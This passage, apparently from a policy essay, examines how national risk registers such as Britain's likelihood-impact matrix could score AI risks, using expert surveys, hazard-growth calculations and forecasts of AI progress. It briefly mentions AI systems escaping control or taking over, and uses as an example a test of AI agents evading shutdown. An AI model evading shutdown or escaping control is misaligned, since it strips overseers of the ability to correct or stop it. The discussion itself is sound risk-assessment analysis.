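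Averaging the panel's estimates before plotting them would remove still more information, including the experts' disagreements and reasons. For dangerous capabilities, the average chance of a catastrophe would score 4 for likelihood, but this score is uncertain because the interval for the average extends past 25%, where the top band begins.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts, and that experts may be especially concerned about the subjects they study. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. The team chose specialists because few general forecasters could tell 24 technical risks apart, but acknowledges that forecasters with a good record might have given more accurate probabilities. In earlier research, such forecasters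 often thought extreme outcomes were much less likely than specialists did.

Saeri and colleagues defend the averages as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. This is limited support, because a tenfold reduction, from 21.5% to about 2%, would lower the British likelihood score from 4 to 3. The forecasting question they cite also concerns a different outcome, 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

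MIT's presentation makes the averages harder to interpret. *Delphi findings*, a guide to the interactive charts, describes one set of bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", although the experts divided points among all five levels rather than choosing one. An average of 20% could mean that every expert gave a catastrophe a 20% chance, or that a fifth of them were certain of one and the rest ruled it out. Saeri and colleagues had collected full distributions to preserve each expert's uncertainty, and they say the Delphi method exposes such disagreements without resolving them.

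The definitions caused other problems. There was no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one expert asked which to choose. Saeri and colleagues explain that they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a trial of the survey, because some existing damage exceeded it, and decided that another level would make the task too demanding. They kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short to avoid anchoring the answers, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm from an AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. If an AI test misses some patients who need a kidney transplant, but those patients would otherwise have had no test, only the first approach counts the missed cases as harm.

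These choices affect the headline result. Saeri and colleagues say small changes to the scale could move domains across the 10% line. They call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. Yet MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's main web page, states that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The two frameworks the paper cites for a similar claim are for dams, where engineers can define a failure much more precisely than the survey defined a catastrophe.

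There is also no record of similar forecasts to check. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and propose repeating the survey as AI changes. A partial test will be possible in September 2030, when the five-year forecast period ends. If the averages are right, the expected number of domains with a catastrophic outcome is at least 2.1, because 18 have a probability of 10% or more and the other six have more than 5%. But if the risks are strongly correlated, seeing no catastrophic outcomes would be only weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. The evidence would be weaker still if governments had adopted new measures against AI risks by then, since the forecasts assumed they would not.

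## Whether a matrix can express deep uncertainty about AI

A government could score AI using the Delphi panel's estimates or those of its own experts, and plot the result as a dot on the matrix. A dot leaves out some information about every risk on the grid, including floods and rail accidents. It would leave out more about AI because the danger may be growing, and experts disagree about how fast.

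### Reversed rankings on the British scale

Risk analysts were criticising matrices long before any government placed AI on one. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed them mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes under 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression. It can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reworks one of Cox's examples, in which a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

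The British bands allow the same mistake. If deaths are the only harm, each risk can be measured by its expected deaths, the probability multiplied by the number of people killed.

| Risk | Chance | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1% | 41 | 4 | 3 | 2.1 |
| B | 4.9% | 200 | 3 | 3 | 9.8 |

Risk B has almost five times as many expected deaths as risk A, but A looks more serious because it is one column to the right. This happens because the small difference in probability crosses a band boundary and the large difference in deaths does not.

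The fivefold bands limit how badly the matrix can misrepresent the difference between two risks. Away from the ends of the scales, two risks in the same cell can differ in expected deaths by a factor of at most about 25. If the likelihood and impact scores are added for each risk and the totals differ by two or more, the risk with the higher total has more expected deaths. If risks lay evenly across the 25 cells and every band had the same fivefold width, about 61% of pairs would pass this test. That is much better than Cox's worst cases, though the other 39% could be in either order.

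Matrices perform worst when common risks are mild and severe ones are rare. Cox found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" in these cases, leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. The risk management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this combination is quite common. In its 2023 register, for example, the UK government gave the assassination of a high-profile public figure a likelihood of over 25% and a limited impact, and a civil nuclear accident a likelihood under 0.2% and a catastrophic impact. AI incidents may follow the same pattern, with many small failures and a much less likely disaster.

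Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, examined how governments, mainly the Dutch, use likelihood-impact matrices. Several of the weaknesses Vlek identified would affect an assessment of AI. Experts estimate likelihood by a mixture of methods, the diagram forces a comparison between scenarios that have little in common, and the rules for deciding which risks are acceptable are unclear. Vlek also warned that an assessment run by experts may pre-empt decisions that belong to political authorities. This matters for AI because an apparently technical assumption about its rate of progress can determine where it ranks.

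### Catastrophes at the top of the scale

Because Britain's top impact band has no upper limit, the ranking can be wrong by far more than a factor of 25. A 20% chance of 1,001 deaths means about 200 expected deaths and scores 4 for likelihood. A 0.1% chance of ten million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths, fifty times as many, but scores only 1. Both risks are in the top impact band, so they share a row on the matrix, with the smaller risk three columns further right.

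Boyd and Wilson (2023) studied how national risk assessments treat catastrophes. They ranked six hypothetical risks by expected deaths while varying the scenario (challenging or worst case), the time horizon (one year or 50), the discount rate on future harm (0% or 3%) and the decision rule. The order changed in seven of the eight analyses. When they plotted the same risks on a matrix, two in the high-priority corner differed twentyfold in expected deaths.

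They also reviewed five real assessments and found that these included few or no global catastrophes. They call this a critical error because some of the missing risks appear to have more expected deaths in a single year than any risk the assessments usually include. Kevin Kohler, whose 2023 report they cite, found that Covid-19 had exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most of the national assessments he examined. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact bands that roughly matched it.

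The comparison of expected deaths relies on probabilities that Boyd and Wilson call highly uncertain, so it can't show where a catastrophe should rank. It is still a good reason to include the scenario in a risk register, because people can dispute its ranking only if it has an entry.

The Cabinet Office could easily repair the capped scale by continuing its fivefold steps upwards, so that ten million deaths would score 10. A danger that changes during the assessment period is harder to deal with.

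### A hazard that grows

Experts can agree on how dangerous AI is today and still give very different probabilities for the next five years. Suppose a particular AI emergency currently has a hazard, or rate of occurrence, of 1% a year. This number and the growth rates below are illustrative and are not estimates of any real risk.

If the hazard changes over time, the chance of at least one emergency in *T* years is

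P = 1 − e^(−*H*)

where *H* is the hazard summed over the whole period. A hazard that starts at *h* and doubles every *d* years has the sum

*H* = (*h* × *d* / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1)

With yearly doubling, for example, *H* over five years is 0.01 × 1.443 × 31, or about 0.447. The chance is then 1 − e^(−0.447), or about 36%.

| Path of the hazard | Yearly hazard after five years | Chance over two years | Score | Chance over five years | Score |
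|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% | 2.0% | 3 | 4.9% | 3 |
| Doubles every two years | 5.7% | 2.8% | 3 | 12.6% | 4 |
| Doubles every year | 32% | 4.2% | 3 | 36% | 5 |

For a two-year period, assessors who believed in these three paths would all report a score of 3, and the register would not show their disagreement. An assessor who expected better safeguards to halve the hazard every year would get 1.1%, which also scores 3. For a five-year period, the three paths score 3, 4 and 5, although everyone agrees about the present danger. For ten years, the chances would be about 9.5%, about 59% and over 99.9%.

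The scores depend on where the starting hazard falls within a band. If it began at 2%, the two-year scores would be 3, 4 and 4, and the five-year scores 4, 4 and 5. The ratios between the probabilities vary less. As long as the probabilities are small, an emergency is about twice as likely over two years if the hazard doubles every year as it is if the hazard stays constant, and about nine times as likely over five years.

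A short assessment period therefore hides disagreement about how AI capabilities will develop, while over a long period the score depends almost entirely on which view assessors take. On the fastest path, more than half of the five-year hazard falls in the fifth year, when assessors know least about what AI systems will be able to do. The Cabinet Office uses two years for malicious threats because they change quickly, which is a good reason to distrust a longer forecast. But a two-year score also leaves out most of the growth in the fastest-growing dangers.

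Frequent updates would help. With yearly doubling, an owner who rescored the risk every year would report 3 now, 4 after one and two years, and 5 after three. That would be a useful warning, but if the government started a five-year programme when the score first rose, the risk would reach the top score three years before the defence was ready.

To score an AI risk over a five-year period, the risk's owner has to choose a theory of AI progress. Even if the owner has good technical reasons for that choice, a minister might see only the resulting 3 or 5. Vlek warned about this kind of pre-emption.

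### How far apart the forecasts were in 2026

Published forecasts of AI progress differ at least as much as the three paths do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting events. Respondents forecast whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and if so, when. To qualify, a system would have to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

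The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% and 25% medians gives a rough chance of 20% by 2039, a date well beyond any British assessment period.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He gave no percentage, and he was forecasting a different event, since a takeover would not require a commercial product or an affordable price. Someone could hold both views, for instance by expecting an unreleased system to escape control long before AI could do every office job. But a risk owner who followed the panel would probably assume a much lower hazard for the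 next three years than one who followed Christiano.

Some shorter-term forecasts have quickly become dated. The same panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

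The speed of AI progress may be changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a main benchmark estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

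This range matters a great deal if danger grows with capability. Again only as an illustration, we can assume that a hazard of 1% a year was doubling every two years at the old pace, and that its growth then sped up by the same factor as the models' progress.

| Pace of progress | Doubling time of the hazard | Chance over two years | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 2 years | 2.8% | 13% |
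| 1.1 times | 1.8 years | 3.0% | 14% |
| 1.4 times | 1.4 years | 3.3% | 19% |
| 1.9 times | 1.1 years | 4.1% | 33% |
| 2.9 times | 0.7 years | 6.2% | 78% |

Different ways of analysing the same benchmarks would give five-year figures from 14% to 78%. METR's figures measure test scores rather than danger, and better models could also strengthen defences, so the hazard might grow much more slowly than the scores or not at all. A government without its own access to Anthropic would also struggle to narrow the range, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

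Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolated further from the same assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI systems keep building better AI, possibly less than a year away. Mowshowitz also accepted that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks.

### What uncertainty lines can repair

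On the page for an AI risk, the Cabinet Office could draw a line from 4.9% to 36% to cover all three paths. This would be better than a single dot, because planners would know not to rely on one number. But the line would look the same if every assessor shared one model and was only unsure about its inputs. When assessors believe in different models, one piece of evidence could rule out a model and sharply change the estimate, and the line doesn't show what that evidence might be.

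Putting the dot at the average would not help. If half the experts expected a constant hazard and half expected it to double every year, the average would be about 20%, which scores 4, and neither group would believe that score. The Delphi averages had the same defect.

Lines are also no help with outcomes that the owner set aside as "highly unlikely variations" before scoring began.

Suppose that an AI incident has a 10% chance of happening within five years. If it happens, there is a 95% chance that engineers contain the system and 50 people die, and a 5% chance that they fail and a million die. A risk owner who set aside the second outcome would score the risk 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, even though that outcome accounts for 5,000 of the 5,005 expected deaths. An uncertainty line would probably not cover the million deaths, because it describes the scenario that the owner kept.

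### The case for scoring AI anyway

Officials who run national risk registers have good answers to some of this criticism. The exact score for AI hardly matters when planners prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. If storms and equipment failures already justify buying a hospital generator, it makes little difference whether the chance of a blackout caused by AI is 5% or 36%.

Ministers also need some kind of ranking, because they must divide a limited budget whether or not anyone has scored AI. Without a score, AI's share may depend on publicity or on which department argues best. *Assessing and Addressing US Health Security Risks* recommends a national risk assessment for the United States partly because it would help the government allocate resources, but adds that the assessment's conclusions can be highly uncertain and should not be the sole basis of any decision.

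An unscored risk may also go without a lead department. By October 2026, the British government had still not named one for loss of control. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told Parliament that the NSRA does not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. This conclusion was based on work that included twelve interviews with civil servants. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) accepted that unprecedented catastrophes are harder to assess than floods or terrorist attacks, and for that reason asked the Cabinet Office to take special care to keep such catastrophes within its process.

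Some risks already in national assessments have unreliable likelihood estimates, as AI would. Boyd and Wilson cite severe solar storms, whose annual likelihood Swiss assessors put at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. The estimated chance of a storm within five years therefore fell from about 6.1% to 0.3%, which would lower its likelihood score on the British scale from 4 to 2. The Swiss still kept solar storms in their assessment.

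Some risk analysts would also reject the idea that deep uncertainty rules out assigning a probability. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, which concerns expert estimates of sea level rise, calls "deep uncertainty" a "fig leaf" for unstructured guesswork. Analysts in fields such as nuclear safety have worked with poor data and untested models for over 50 years. On this view, a probability records what an expert believes, so there is no unknown "true" distribution to wait for. Analysts can check how accurate each expert has been and give more weight to the better ones.

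*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues instead that past accidents and technical breakthroughs are too different from human extinction by AI to support a numerical estimate of its probability, and that such estimates lack the justification that legitimate policy needs. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* similarly defends a strict meaning of uncertainty, in which there is no firm basis for probabilities even though a mathematical method can always produce them.

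The objection is strongest for extinction. A register would more likely contain a smaller emergency, such as AI agents disabling a payment network, and assessors could learn something about that from ordinary software failures and near misses. The defence of expert judgement also has a weakness, because it depends on testing how accurate the experts are. Next year's benchmark results would make good test questions, but someone who predicts test scores well may be no better than others at predicting disasters. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 numerical claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard and found no single best method for making them.

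A rough score for a specific AI emergency is therefore defensible if the entry states which trajectory it assumes. A planner who sees "4, assuming the hazard doubles every two years" can question that assumption and ask what happens if the hazard doubles every year, which they couldn't do from the score alone.

### Several scored scenarios

Giving AI more than one scenario would be the smallest change to current practice. The UK government already scores coastal, river and surface water floods separately. In the earlier example, the contained AI incident would score 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and the uncontained one would score 2 and 5. Planners would see both scenarios, as the reviews of pandemic planning recommended for diseases.

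Each extra scenario takes staff time, and someone has to decide which ones to include. Splitting a risk also lowers its likelihood scores. If an owner divides a 6% risk into three 2% scenarios, each scores 3 instead of 4, even though the total danger hasn't changed. A department could make its risk look smaller by describing it in more detail, unless the register also printed the combined likelihood.

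Separate scenarios would not settle the argument about speed either, because the owner would still have to assume a trajectory to score each scenario, or score it several times.

### Probability distributions

Assessors could instead publish the chance of reaching each level of harm. An entry might give an 8% chance of at least ten deaths, a 2% chance of at least 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of at least a million. This would show the worst outcomes and avoid arbitrary band boundaries. Boyd and Wilson would replace the matrix with a list of risks ranked by expected harm, once people had agreed on the types of scenario, the timeframe and the discount rate.

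Such a list would correct the reversals on the British scale. But it would also give great weight to the numbers that experts know least about. If ten million lives are at stake, a probability of 0.01% gives 1,000 expected deaths and a probability of 0.1% gives 10,000. Few people could justify choosing one of these probabilities over the other for an AI catastrophe, yet the choice could move AI from the middle of the list to the top.

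A single distribution averaged across experts would hide their competing models, just as the averaged dot does. Assessors would instead have to publish one distribution for each trajectory, which busy ministers might not read. The methods are also unfinished. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, a 2026 research agenda, still lists better ways to represent deep uncertainty, including uncertainty about model structure, among its priorities.

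### Scores conditional on measured capabilities

Much of the disagreement about AI is about when systems will gain an ability rather than what would happen once they had it. A conditional score separates those questions. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar approach in a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict the pace of AI progress and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions.

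For a risk register, let *c* be the chance that AI gains a specified ability within the assessment period. Let *a* be the chance of an emergency if it does, and *b* the chance if it does not. The overall chance is

P = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

Suppose all the experts accept 20% for *a* and 1% for *b*, but half of them put *c* at 5% and half at 80%. The two groups' overall estimates are then about 2% and 16%, which score 3 and 4. The register could print 20% and 1%, and show the dispute about *c* separately. If tests later showed that AI had the ability, planners could switch to the 20% figure without reopening the argument about timing.

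A conditional score is only useful if the tests it depends on work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, meaning that models already score near the maximum and the tests can register little further improvement. A conditional score could therefore stay low because the test had stopped working.

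The Treasury would still need a value for *c* before it could compare AI with floods, but it would have to choose one openly instead of accepting one that a risk owner had built into the score. That would answer part of Vlek's objection, because the people responsible for spending would make the judgement themselves.

### Plans with signposts

A government can also prepare without settling on a likelihood, by agreeing in advance which developments will trigger action. For example, it might appoint a lead department once AI agents show in an agreed test that they can evade shutdown, or rehearse isolating hospital networks after a set number of near misses.

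Suppose a defence against the earlier hazard, which starts at 1% a year, takes two years to build and has to be ready when the hazard reaches 8%. If the hazard doubles every year, it will reach 8% in three years, so work must start in one year, when the hazard is 2%. If it doubles every two years, it will reach 8% in six years, so work can wait four years, until the hazard is 4%.

A trigger at 2% would be early enough on both paths. On the slower one, the government would start after two years and finish after four, two years before it needed the defence. Officials could estimate the cost of spending two years early and compare it with the harm from being late, without having to decide which group of forecasters to believe.

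Nobody can observe the hazard directly, so officials would have to use test results or incident counts, and people can disagree about whether those have reached the trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes such a case. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

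If a signpost is vague, the department that would have to pay for the response can argue that nothing has happened yet. If it is too sensitive, officials may start to ignore it after a few false alarms. A government could reduce both problems by letting an outside body with access to the evidence decide when a signpost has been reached, and by attaching cheap actions, such as a tabletop exercise, to the earliest signposts.
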